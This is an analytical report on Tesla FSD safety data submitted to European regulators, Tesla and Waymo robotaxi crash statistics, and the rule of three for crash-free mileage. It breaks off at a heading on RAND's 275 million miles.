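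In October 2025, FSD had 15 major collisions in 13 million miles on local access roads, or 1.16 per million, slightly more than the manual rate of 1.03. At FSD's rate over the previous nine months, there would have been about six. A jump like this would be unusual in any one road class, but the tables contain dozens of quarterly figures, and a few will be unusually high or low by chance. Data for November and December would show whether the higher rate lasted.

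### American collisions, European roads

Tesla had no European customers on FSD when it compiled this evidence, so every FSD collision in the dashboard's rates happened in North America. RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, because the software and its functions differ.

European and North American roads also differ. Europeans who drive Teslas manually have 38–45% fewer major collisions per mile than North Americans on the same class of road, which is why FSD's advantage shrinks so much in the last column of the table. Tesla writes in one summary that American FSD outperforms European manual driving on every road class, but its own figures show a tie on highways, and the difference on local access roads could easily be due to chance. If FSD kept its American collision rates on the mix of roads that European Tesla owners drive, it would have about 14% fewer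 major collisions than they do driving manually.

This comparison could be unfair to FSD, because its collision rate comes from driving on American roads among American drivers. If European roads are safer for everyone, FSD should have fewer collisions there too, and might keep its full advantage. But Europe's lower rate may come partly from more careful drivers, in which case FSD would have fewer human mistakes to prevent. We can't tell from American data which explanation is right.

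### Braking, lane changes and attention

Collisions are rare, so Tesla's second study uses more frequent events as substitutes. The most useful is automatic emergency braking, which activates when the car detects an imminent collision. In North America, it activated 73–84% less often per mile with FSD on than in manual driving. Tesla interprets this as fewer near misses.

That is plausible, but the count could be low for two other reasons. A driver supervising FSD may brake before the emergency system does. FSD and emergency braking also depend on the same cameras, so an obstacle that neither detects leaves no record of a near miss.

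The European test cars did much better than manual driving on highways, arterials and urban collectors. On local access roads they had 37 emergency-braking events in 54,000 miles, a rate of 683 per million miles compared with 654 for customers driving manually. Tesla rightly notes that the sample is small and mixes software versions, but its summary for regulators says the European rates were 77–97% lower and does not mention the result on local access roads.

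FSD also braked and accelerated hard much less often than manual drivers, and it corners more smoothly than most people. On European non-highway roads, the test cars reached the regulatory threshold for sideways acceleration, 3 metres per second squared, about once every 3.3 miles, compared with about once every 0.9 miles for manual drivers. That is still too often to support Tesla's claim that FSD "already rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold".

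The third study compares 377 million lane changes on FSD with 500 million manual ones, all made in October and November 2025. All the cars had Hardware 4 and owners who had turned on the FSD option, which removes the difference between old and new Teslas that weakens the main collision study. On highways, there were eight minor collisions in 163 million FSD lane changes and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% lower rate with FSD. There were no major collisions during FSD lane changes on highways or other roads.

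The 99% reduction is surprisingly large, given that FSD's minor highway collisions fell by only about half overall. FSD may be exceptionally good at lane changes because its cameras watch every side of the car at once. Part of the reduction could also come from how Tesla assigned the collisions. If a driver grabs the wheel halfway through a bad lane change and then hits something, the collision might count as manual. Tesla applies its five-second rule in the main collision study but does not say whether it applied the rule to lane changes.

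Tesla uses the same study to argue that drivers stay attentive. In North America, 2.5% of FSD lane changes, or 13 million in two months, came within seven seconds of a driver-monitoring warning. Tesla wants permission for FSD to start a manoeuvre shortly after such a warning. In Europe, Tesla tracked where drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes. Before moving right, 92% of drivers using FSD checked a mirror, side window or screen, compared with 81% of those driving by hand. But these were Tesla engineering drivers, whose job was to watch the system.

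The fourth study found a third as many signs of fatigue per mile on FSD as in manual highway driving. It covers only 1.6 million FSD miles and can't show how months of uneventful driving affect attention, which is critics' main worry.

### A million test miles without a crash

The sixth study reports that Tesla's engineering drivers drove 993,940 miles on FSD in Europe with no collision caused by FSD. Elsewhere in the dashboard, Tesla gives 793,000 miles, apparently an earlier total. They drove the most in Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and only 40,000 miles in Finland.

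At their usual rate, ordinary Europeans driving Teslas by hand would have had about one collision, major or minor, over the same miles, so a record of no collisions would not be surprising even if FSD made no difference. The same study covers nearly two million miles that Tesla's trained drivers drove by hand to collect training data, also without a collision.

### The fixed routes

Tesla's seventh study is the closest it has come to publishing an intervention rate. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers repeated set routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla chose the routes for their difficult junctions, cyclists, trams and narrow roads, and FSD had not trained on them. Each encounter with a feature such as a crosswalk or traffic light counted as one test, which FSD failed if the driver had to step in to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

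| Feature | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| Highway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |

FSD passed 99% of about 233,000 tests across all 24 features, but a car meets hundreds of these features on each run. Tesla lists 2,267 failed tests over 611 runs covering roughly 22,900 kilometres, which is nearly four failures per run, or one every 10 kilometres. The number of interventions may be lower than the number of failed tests, because a single mistake at a junction could fail both the traffic-light test and the intersection test. On the other hand, Tesla left out any disengagement that happened between the chosen features.

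Tesla says none of the failures was safety-critical. Many were probably minor, such as a car drifting into an empty bus lane. But by Tesla's criteria, a driver had to prevent danger or a violation at about one traffic light in 40 and one stop sign in 14. NHTSA is investigating FSD for running red lights in the US, so the details of those 846 traffic-light failures would be worth publishing.

The routes are deliberately hard, and Tesla says they do not represent ordinary driving, so the failure rate doesn't apply to a typical trip. Tesla sorts the results by weather and time of day, which partly fills a gap in the fleet-wide studies. Pass rates were mostly similar in rain. The tests ended in late November, so they provide little evidence about snow and ice.

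### What European customers' cars have recorded

Since April, Tesla has also been able to publish data from European customers. Vasquez reproduces the first release, which covers the Netherlands. In late July, IT之家 relayed the second, which covers the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania.

| Data | Highways | Other roads | Tesla's headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 10 April to 5 June | 16.6 million km, no collisions | 7.0 million km, 3 collisions | 3.5 times fewer collisions than manual driving |
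| Five countries, April to July | 41.9 million km, no major collisions | 23.8 million km, 6 collisions | More than 5.2 times safer |

In the Dutch data, manually driven Teslas had 33 collisions in 158.7 million kilometres on highways and 109 in 152.9 million kilometres on other roads. Teslas using FSD had three collisions in 7 million non-highway kilometres. At the manual rate for those roads, they would have had about five. The difference could easily be due to chance.

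The July figures are much stronger. At the Dutch rates for manual driving, the same distances would have produced about nine collisions on highways, where FSD had none, and 17 on other roads, where it had six. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The ratio of expected to actual collisions on other roads, about 2.8, is the more informative. Tesla also claims a ratio of 8.5 on highways, but calculating one would mean dividing by zero, and Tesla seems to have counted the zero as a one.

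These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the American ones, and some of those weaknesses may be worse. The first owners to try FSD in a new market are probably keen and attentive. FSD runs only on Hardware 4 cars there, while the Dutch figures for manual driving cover Tesla drivers in general. The releases also divide the data only into highways and other roads, which is less detail than Tesla gave regulators.

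It is unclear what Tesla counts as a collision in these releases. Vasquez writes that the count includes every scrape, but the Dutch rate of one collision per 1.4 million kilometres of manual driving off the highway is far too low for that. The Dutch rate falls between the dashboard's two European rates for manual driving on such roads, which are one major collision per 3.8 million kilometres and one major or minor collision per million.

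RDW said in June that Dutch customers had driven about 24 million kilometres on FSD "without any relevant incidents". Tesla had already counted three collisions over almost the same distance. Both statements could be true if RDW thought FSD was not to blame or the collisions were trivial, but neither RDW nor Tesla has explained them.

*Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor* (Hesse, 2026) reports that by 1 September, more than 70,000 drivers in the five countries were covering over a million kilometres a day on FSD. Tesla's headline ratio had fallen from 5.2 to 4.1. With so few collisions, two or three more can move the ratio that far, so the drop doesn't indicate that FSD had got worse, but it does show that any single multiple is weak evidence. A comparison from Belgium that circulated later that month counted one off-highway collision for FSD and 150 for manually driven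 Teslas (Matta, *150 vs. 1*). It also means almost nothing without the miles driven in each group.

### The American figures that Tesla also sent

Tesla gave European officials the headline statistics from its American website alongside the detailed evidence. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) draws on correspondence the agency obtained through records requests. In November 2024, Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager emailed Swedish regulators a presentation that included the claim of seven times fewer crashes and the estimate of 32,000 lives saved.

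RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests. A Swedish investigator said his agency looks beyond headline figures. The statistics may have had more influence in Greece, where a regulator explaining why the country wanted to approve FSD cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a large drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not say whether the data was Tesla's. In Norway, which is outside the EU, owners sent Tesla's figures to the road authority, and an official answered that the numbers were "self-produced" and hard to match with the authorities' accident statistics.

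### What outsiders still cannot check

Tesla deserves credit for publishing counts and miles instead of bare ratios. Anyone can recalculate the ratios in its collision study, and those between FSD and manual driving come out almost exactly as Tesla gives them. Some of the changes from year to year do not. Tesla reports that major collisions per mile in manual highway driving rose by 4.6% from 2024 to 2025, but its own counts and mileage give a fall of about 0.8%. The difference matters because Tesla cites that rise to argue that FSD's increase on highways was part of a general trend. What nobody outside can test is whether the counts themselves are correct. Tesla has not released:

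- records of the individual collisions, which would show what happened, who was hurt and whether FSD was on
- mileage by weather, light or traffic
- disengagement rates for customers, in Europe or North America
- the monthly reports that it sends to RDW.

RDW has not published its test results, but it says its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and checked that the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. Tesla's American statistics have never publicly had this kind of outside scrutiny. The scope of the review is uncertain. Tesla says the joint audit checked which collisions belonged to FSD and removed duplicates. RDW describes an assessment of cars driven in Europe, and it did not tell Reuters whether it had assessed Tesla's American safety statistics, which the dashboard's collision ratios depend on.

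ETSC's spokesman, Dudley Curtis, proposed that Tesla give its data to a university and let a qualified researcher verify it. No independent team appears to have replicated the results.

### The dispute over speed

The most persistent objection concerns speeding. Traficom explains that a driver can set FSD to go up to 50% above the speed limit it detects, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The car still adapts its speed to traffic, and on Finnish motorways it cannot exceed 120 km/h. Tesla argues that FSD sometimes misreads the limit, and that a car can disrupt traffic by driving too slowly or by obeying a limit that everyone else ignores.

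Tesla's eighth study supports this argument with 708 random moments when its European test cars were exceeding the detected speed limit. Tesla dropped the slowest cases, and in 98% of the remaining 680, FSD was going no faster than the median car around it. The study is relevant to the exemption that Tesla asked for, but it included only moments when another vehicle was nearby and travelling in the same direction. It therefore doesn't cover an empty street at night, where there is no traffic to match and a driver who has chosen a high setting may simply be speeding.

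Any car can break the speed limit, and ordinary cruise control will do so on request, but regulators are deciding whether to waive a rule for FSD specifically. A driver can already correct a misread limit with the accelerator. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) urges the Commission and member states to reject two of FSD's speed functions. Traficom is less hostile but warns that the setting makes deliberate speeding easier in Finland, where speeding is already very common.

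### Winter roads, inattention and crash investigations

Traficom views FSD positively overall, saying that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. But it has doubts about what happens when the driver has to take over. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it, possibly while FSD is turning it, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. That extra step could matter at speed on ice. Traficom also questions how FSD will overtake on two-way roads where bends and hills hide oncoming cars. None of Tesla's eight studies measures either risk separately.

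Other Nordic officials raised similar concerns when the committee first discussed FSD in May, and objected that its name misleads buyers (EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*). Tesla has since renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. According to Schock (2026), in *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Daten vor EU-Abstimmung am 6.10*, France objected that FSD drove too fast when following traffic and did not monitor drivers well enough.

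ETSC wants governments to wait for better evidence. In June it wrote to the transport ministers of the countries that had not yet accepted FSD, arguing that no public evidence showed either that FSD improves safety or that it brings no new risks. Tesla has published a good deal since then, so "no evidence" would now be too strong. ETSC's question about overreliance remains open, because RDW's tests and Tesla's trained drivers can't show how ordinary owners will behave after months of use.

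ETSC also asked who would investigate a serious crash. The US has the National Transportation Safety Board, which opened an investigation of the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, but Europe has no equivalent for road vehicles. If FSD killed someone in Estonia, it is not clear who would lead a technical investigation or how the findings would reach other countries where cars run the same software. Monthly reports to RDW do not solve this problem, because RDW approved the system and would not be an independent investigator of its failures.

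### The meeting on 15 December

The committee has discussed FSD several times without voting. The Netherlands submitted a list of adjustments on 10 November, but the Commission wrote in a letter of 27 November that the system still needed changes to resolve safety concerns, according to Matta's *Tesla FSD*. The required changes are not public, so it is unclear whether any cut in the 50% speed margin will be large enough.

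The next meeting has moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. Twelve EU countries, not including Germany, already allow FSD on their roads. France, which has about 15% of the EU's population, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Reuters, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026).

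## How do Waymo and other companies report safety, and how do Tesla's robotaxis compare?

Tesla gave European regulators collision counts and mileage, but not data on the individual collisions. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes all three, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rates and argue about them in detail. Tesla publishes much less about its robotaxis than about FSD, so journalists have had to estimate how often the robotaxis crash.

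### What Waymo publishes

Waymo keeps a public web page of safety data and updates it as NHTSA releases new crash reports. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It calculates the same reduction for crashes that set off an airbag, and a 95% reduction for crashes that caused serious injury or death.

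Readers can download four files:

- the miles driven in each city
- a list of crashes, with NHTSA's report number for each and whether it caused an injury or set off an airbag
- crash totals and human benchmarks, by city and type of crash
- Waymo's miles, the public's miles and the public's crashes in each small square of the map.

Outsiders can check the crash list by looking up each crash in NHTSA's file, which usually includes an account of what happened, although companies redact parts of many accounts. The newsletter Understanding AI regularly checks whether Waymo has classified its crashes correctly and has occasionally found errors, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*.

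The mileage is harder to verify because it comes from Waymo alone, and NHTSA doesn't collect a figure to compare it with. Waymo also doesn't break the mileage down by weather or time of day.

### From 80 crashes to an 82% reduction

Airbag crashes show how Waymo gets from a raw count to a percentage:

1. Waymo counts its crash reports to NHTSA in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and those in which it was legally parked, because police records wouldn't count such a car as involved. That leaves 80 crashes.
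2. It divides by 271.3 million miles, which gives 0.29 crashes per million miles.
3. From police and traffic data, it calculates how often human drivers in the same cities are in airbag crashes. The answer is 1.61 per million miles.
4. At that rate, human drivers would have had 437 such crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo had 357 fewer, a reduction of 82%.

The same calculation works city by city (the counts here follow from Waymo's published rates):

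| City | Driverless miles | Airbag crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's airbag crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 122 | 28 | 77% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 159 | 26 | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 83 | 19 | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 49 | 5 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| All | 271.3 million | 437 | 80 | 82% |

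With 80 crashes, chance could plausibly put the true reduction anywhere from about 77% to 85%. It can't explain the whole gap.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 241 expected for human drivers, and no single-vehicle airbag crashes, compared with 54 expected. It had 34 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 57 expected, which is a much smaller reduction. In many of those crashes, another driver probably ran into the Waymo.

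### Choosing the human drivers

Waymo's safety comparison depends as much on the human benchmark as on its own crash count. Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32% that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

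An independent study from July 2026 makes it possible to test the weighting. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurers' institute IIHS, calculated human crash rates for whole urban areas, also without freeways, and did not weight them towards Waymo's districts. These are the two sets of human rates for injury crashes, per million miles, with Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes removed:

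| City | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Waymo's and IIHS's benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. Much of that difference is probably geographic, because Waymo's cars concentrate in the crowded city, while IIHS's figure includes the surrounding suburbs. Waymo's choice of benchmark is defensible, but it greatly affects the result. The reduction in injury crashes would be about 68% using IIHS's rates in these four cities, with Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes added back.

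In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers, who are professionals, and concluded that Waymo's cars were in crashes causing death or serious injury 1.5 times as often. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) points out that a third of the statistical case is one crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and pushed one of them into an empty Waymo. Comparing robotaxis with the drivers they would replace is sensible, but about three crashes are far too few to establish a ratio of 1.5.

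### Who has checked the results

Waymo's method comes from papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues built benchmarks for human drivers in 2024. Kusano and colleagues then compared Waymo's crash rates with those benchmarks over 7.1 million driverless miles, and in 2025 over 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the 7.1-million-mile results as 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. According to InsideEVs, Waymo's own engineers wrote the 2025 study. Peer reviewers can assess whether a method is sound, but they don't normally audit a company's mileage.

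The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study of insurance claims, in collaboration with Waymo, that covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than for human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo's advantage hardly changes when the human drivers also have new cars, whereas Tesla's comparison with the average American vehicle depends heavily on that vehicle's age.

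Teoh and his two co-authors made the most independent check. Waymo lists IIHS as a research partner, but Waymo employees did not write the study. The researchers read the narratives of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash count. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

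Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there. According to Streetsblog SF (2026), Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its earlier work.

Teoh and colleagues caution that their results have limits. Judging narratives is subjective. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt, although this can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes. Waymo also drove on slower roads. The speed limit was 25 mph or less in 48% of its crashes, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The study could cover only Waymo because no other company had released enough mileage data.

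### Deaths, and the case that nobody knows yet

In January 2026, six months before the IIHS study, Bloomberg published *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), which reported that independent researchers were unconvinced. Henry Liu, who leads a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. He also noted that Waymo mostly uses slow roads and that software updates could make its earlier safety record irrelevant. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the influence of remote staff was unknown.

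Zipper also considered deaths. By then Waymo's cars had driven around 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that this death rate was higher than the average for American drivers, which is about one death per 80 million miles. But he and Philip Koopman agreed that Waymo had driven too few miles for firm conclusions.

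Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, replied in the same article, citing a more than tenfold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death. He accepted that there was "not yet sufficient mileage to make statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone". To answer the complaint about raw data, Waymo pointed to the crash and location files it publishes.

The Argument's rebuttal, whose author discloses having a spouse who works at Google, identifies a flaw in the death comparison. A two-car collision that kills one person causes one death but involves two cars in a fatal crash. Raifman's calculation counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo in full, while the 80-million-mile figure for human drivers is total miles driven divided by total deaths. Counted the same way as Waymo's cars, human drivers go about 56 million miles per fatal crash, compared with Waymo's 64 million,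 but two deaths are too few to establish which is safer.

Zipper is right that the question of deaths is still open for robotaxis in general, since Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have released so little data. But his conclusion that we don't know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash doesn't follow for Waymo. Airbag and injury crashes are frequent enough to compare, and IIHS has since produced an analysis that Waymo didn't write. The worry about software updates has also weakened, because Waymo's reduction in injury crashes moved only from 80% to 82% between September 2025 and June 2026, while its total mileage more than doubled.

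Zipper's last objection is that driverless cars may lead people to travel farther. If the cars are 20% safer per mile but people travel 30% farther, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel out its benefit, but that figure is too low. If Waymos replace human-driven cars and have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, people would have to travel more than five times as far before such crashes increased. However, a Waymo trip adds risk if it replaces a train journey or if nobody would otherwise have made it.

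### Harms that crash counts miss

Waymo's percentages count only crashes, so they leave out other ways a driverless car can do harm. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, The Verge Today (2026) reports. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in place and jammed major intersections. Waymo also issued a recall that month because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses.

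NHTSA is reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis speeding in school zones. The petition is based on three videos, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. Crash data would not show such speeding unless it led to a crash.

### Waymo and supervised FSD in town

Waymo also publishes a measure close to Tesla's "major collision", because it counts only crashes in which Waymo's own car deploys an airbag. Waymo has about one such crash every 20 million miles. In Tesla's November 2025 figures, cars on FSD had one major collision every 2.9 million non-highway miles, with a human ready to take over.

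The sevenfold gap is probably too large to be an artefact, but the comparison is imprecise. Tesla also counts crashes in which only a seat-belt pretensioner fires. FSD's off-highway miles come from across the United States and Canada, including fast rural roads, while Waymo drives in selected cities that it has prepared for.

The same data cast further doubt on Tesla's figure for the average American driver, which is one major collision every 505,000 miles off the highway. Human drivers in Waymo's cities go about 940,000 miles between police-reported crashes that deploy an airbag in their own vehicle. Waymo operates in dense areas where crashes are frequent, so its benchmark should show fewer miles between crashes than a national average, but it shows almost twice as many. This fits the objection that Tesla's figure includes many tow-away crashes in which no airbag deployed.

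### "No crashes attributed to the system"

GM and Ford sell hands-free Level 2 systems for highways, and neither appears to publish a crash rate for them. In October 2025 GM said that customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise without a reported crash attributed to the technology. Ford has publicised how much its customers drive hands-free with BlueCruise, but that figure doesn't measure safety. Two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise would make it hard for Ford to make a claim like GM's.

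GM's statement could be true even if Super Cruise cars crashed many times. If they crashed as often as people driving Teslas by hand on highways, they would have had about 150 major collisions in 700 million miles. GM could truthfully attribute none of those collisions to Super Cruise, whether the system was good or bad, because the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for everything it does.

The IIHS study shows how much counting only at-fault crashes can change the results, even for driverless cars. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, the researchers judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10. Comparing only those 10 with all human crashes would have raised Waymo's crash reduction from 68% to 95%. A fair comparison of at-fault crashes would need the same judgement about every human crash, which the police data don't reliably contain.

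Tesla's July 2026 claim of "zero notable incidents" among its driverless robotaxis was of this kind. According to Compton, Ashok Elluswamy said that in any reported incidents, others had hit Tesla's stationary cars. Tesla had been reporting about three driverless crashes a month to NHTSA since May. Tesla itself judged which incidents were "notable", and readers had no list of crashes to check that judgement against.

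### "Four times worse than humans"

Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin in the service's first eight months, when nearly all the cars had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Electrek estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, and other outlets repeated its conclusion that they crashed more often than human drivers. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) sets out the calculation. The robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, while Tesla says the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, four times as far. Compared with another common figure, one crash every 500,000 miles, the robotaxis crashed more than eight times as often.

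The mileage is uncertain. Carscoops used about 500,000 miles for July to November 2025, while the later estimate started from Tesla's figure of roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. Electrek, as quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), extended that total to 800,000 by mid-January. That adds only 100,000 miles in six weeks, half the average pace of the preceding months. At an unchanged pace, the total would have been about 900,000, or one crash every 64,000 miles.

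"Paid miles" may also leave out empty trips between passengers, although crashes on those trips still have to be reported. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is empty. If the same share of Tesla's mileage were empty and its figure covered only trips with passengers, its cars would have driven about 114,000 miles per crash, and "four times worse" would become "two times worse."

The benchmark has two bigger problems. First, the robotaxi reports include much gentler contacts than the near-deployments that Tesla counts as minor collisions. In the five newest of the 14 crashes, one car backed into an object at 1 mph and another at 2 mph, one hit a truck at 4 mph, and one was standing still when it and a bus collided. Only the fifth, which hit a fixed object at 17 mph, would clearly belong in Tesla's category. Second, the 229,000 miles include highway driving, where collisions are rarer.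 Tesla's averages suggest a figure closer to 165,000 for other roads, which would lower the multiple to about three.

The figure of 500,000 miles is wrong for a different reason. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles, or one per 540,000 miles. But those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the average vehicle was in a crash every 300,000 miles. Tesla's robotaxi rate is also per vehicle, so it should be compared with the 300,000 figure, which reduces "eight times worse" to about five times. Many robotaxi reports also describe bumps that nobody would report to the police.

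The IIHS data allow a fairer test. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles off the freeway, or about three in 800,000 miles. In IIHS's study, 22% of reports were serious enough to take to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 reports, it would have had about three such crashes, no worse than human drivers. Tesla's share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some very minor crashes just before the service began. If the share were half, Tesla would have had seven such crashes, or two and a half times the human rate.

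On this evidence, the first robotaxis crashed between one and a few times as often as human drivers. Even matching human drivers would be unimpressive, because a trained monitor was there to prevent crashes. If the software needed the monitor to match them, it would be more dangerous than they are without one.

### The record without monitors

Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025 in NHTSA's data through September 2026. Nineteen happened with monitors and 24 without, after Tesla began removing them in January. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about 80,000 miles per reported crash.

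Motorhead's figures suggest that mileage is growing faster than crashes, although Motorhead argues the opposite. Tesla reported nine driverless crashes from May to July, by which time its cars had driven a little over 380,000 miles. It reported 15 in August and September, over roughly 1.5 million more miles. That would be an improvement from about one crash every 45,000 miles to one every 100,000. With so few crashes, chance may explain some of the improvement.

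Human drivers in Austin would have had about seven police-reported crashes over 2 million miles. Tesla's driverless cars would do at least as well if no more than seven of the 24 reports, or 29%, described a crash that a person would have reported to the police. Tesla redacts the narratives in most of its reports, so outsiders can't easily tell how many did.

Tesla's injury record looks better. Motorhead mentions one injury among the driverless crashes. Human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over the same distance, by Waymo's benchmark for Austin. Tesla's small, low-speed service areas would make injuries less likely for any driver, so the gap doesn't show that its software is safer. The injury was probably from a September crash in Dallas, in which a robotaxi hit a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record's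 *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator had taken control of the robotaxi, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Passengers and other road users can reasonably count these crashes against the service, but the crashes are weak evidence of how well the software drives. Excluding the three since January would leave 21 driverless crashes.

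Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater built as a taxi, to the Austin service in September. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that injured people happened during tests at higher speeds with a driver on board (Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Tesla has not published separate mileage for the Cybercab, and some of the eight crashes may already be in Motorhead's count.

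Waymo's record in Austin allows a rough comparison with Tesla's. Waymo had reported about 50 incidents there by February 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Its cars had driven 6.3 million miles in the city by the previous September and many more since, all without a monitor, so they had gone at least 127,000 miles per incident. Tesla's cars, which had monitors, had gone around 60,000. Waymo's total may also include minor contacts from before June 2025, when the reporting rules were broader. Tesla's driverless cars have since narrowed the gap, but they have driven less than a hundredth as far as Waymo's.

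## How much driving would it take to verify FSD road by road?

Tesla's driverless taxis have not yet driven enough miles to establish a precise crash rate. Customers using FSD have driven billions of miles, but those miles are spread across a vast road network, all kinds of weather and many versions of the software. Each road accounts for only a small share of them, and a small number of miles can prove very little, even if nobody crashes.

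### The rule of three

Suppose a car crashes at an average rate of r per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Over n miles it will have rn crashes on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the probability of exactly k crashes:

P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k ÷ k!

For no crashes, k is 0 and the formula reduces to e^(−rn). A long crash-free record makes high values of r implausible, because they would usually have produced at least one crash. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

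e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, or about 3, and r = 3/n.

After n miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial or in a subgroup of it, such as one age band, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. To show that crashes happen no more than once in a given distance, a car must drive about three times that distance without one.

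### RAND's 275 million miles

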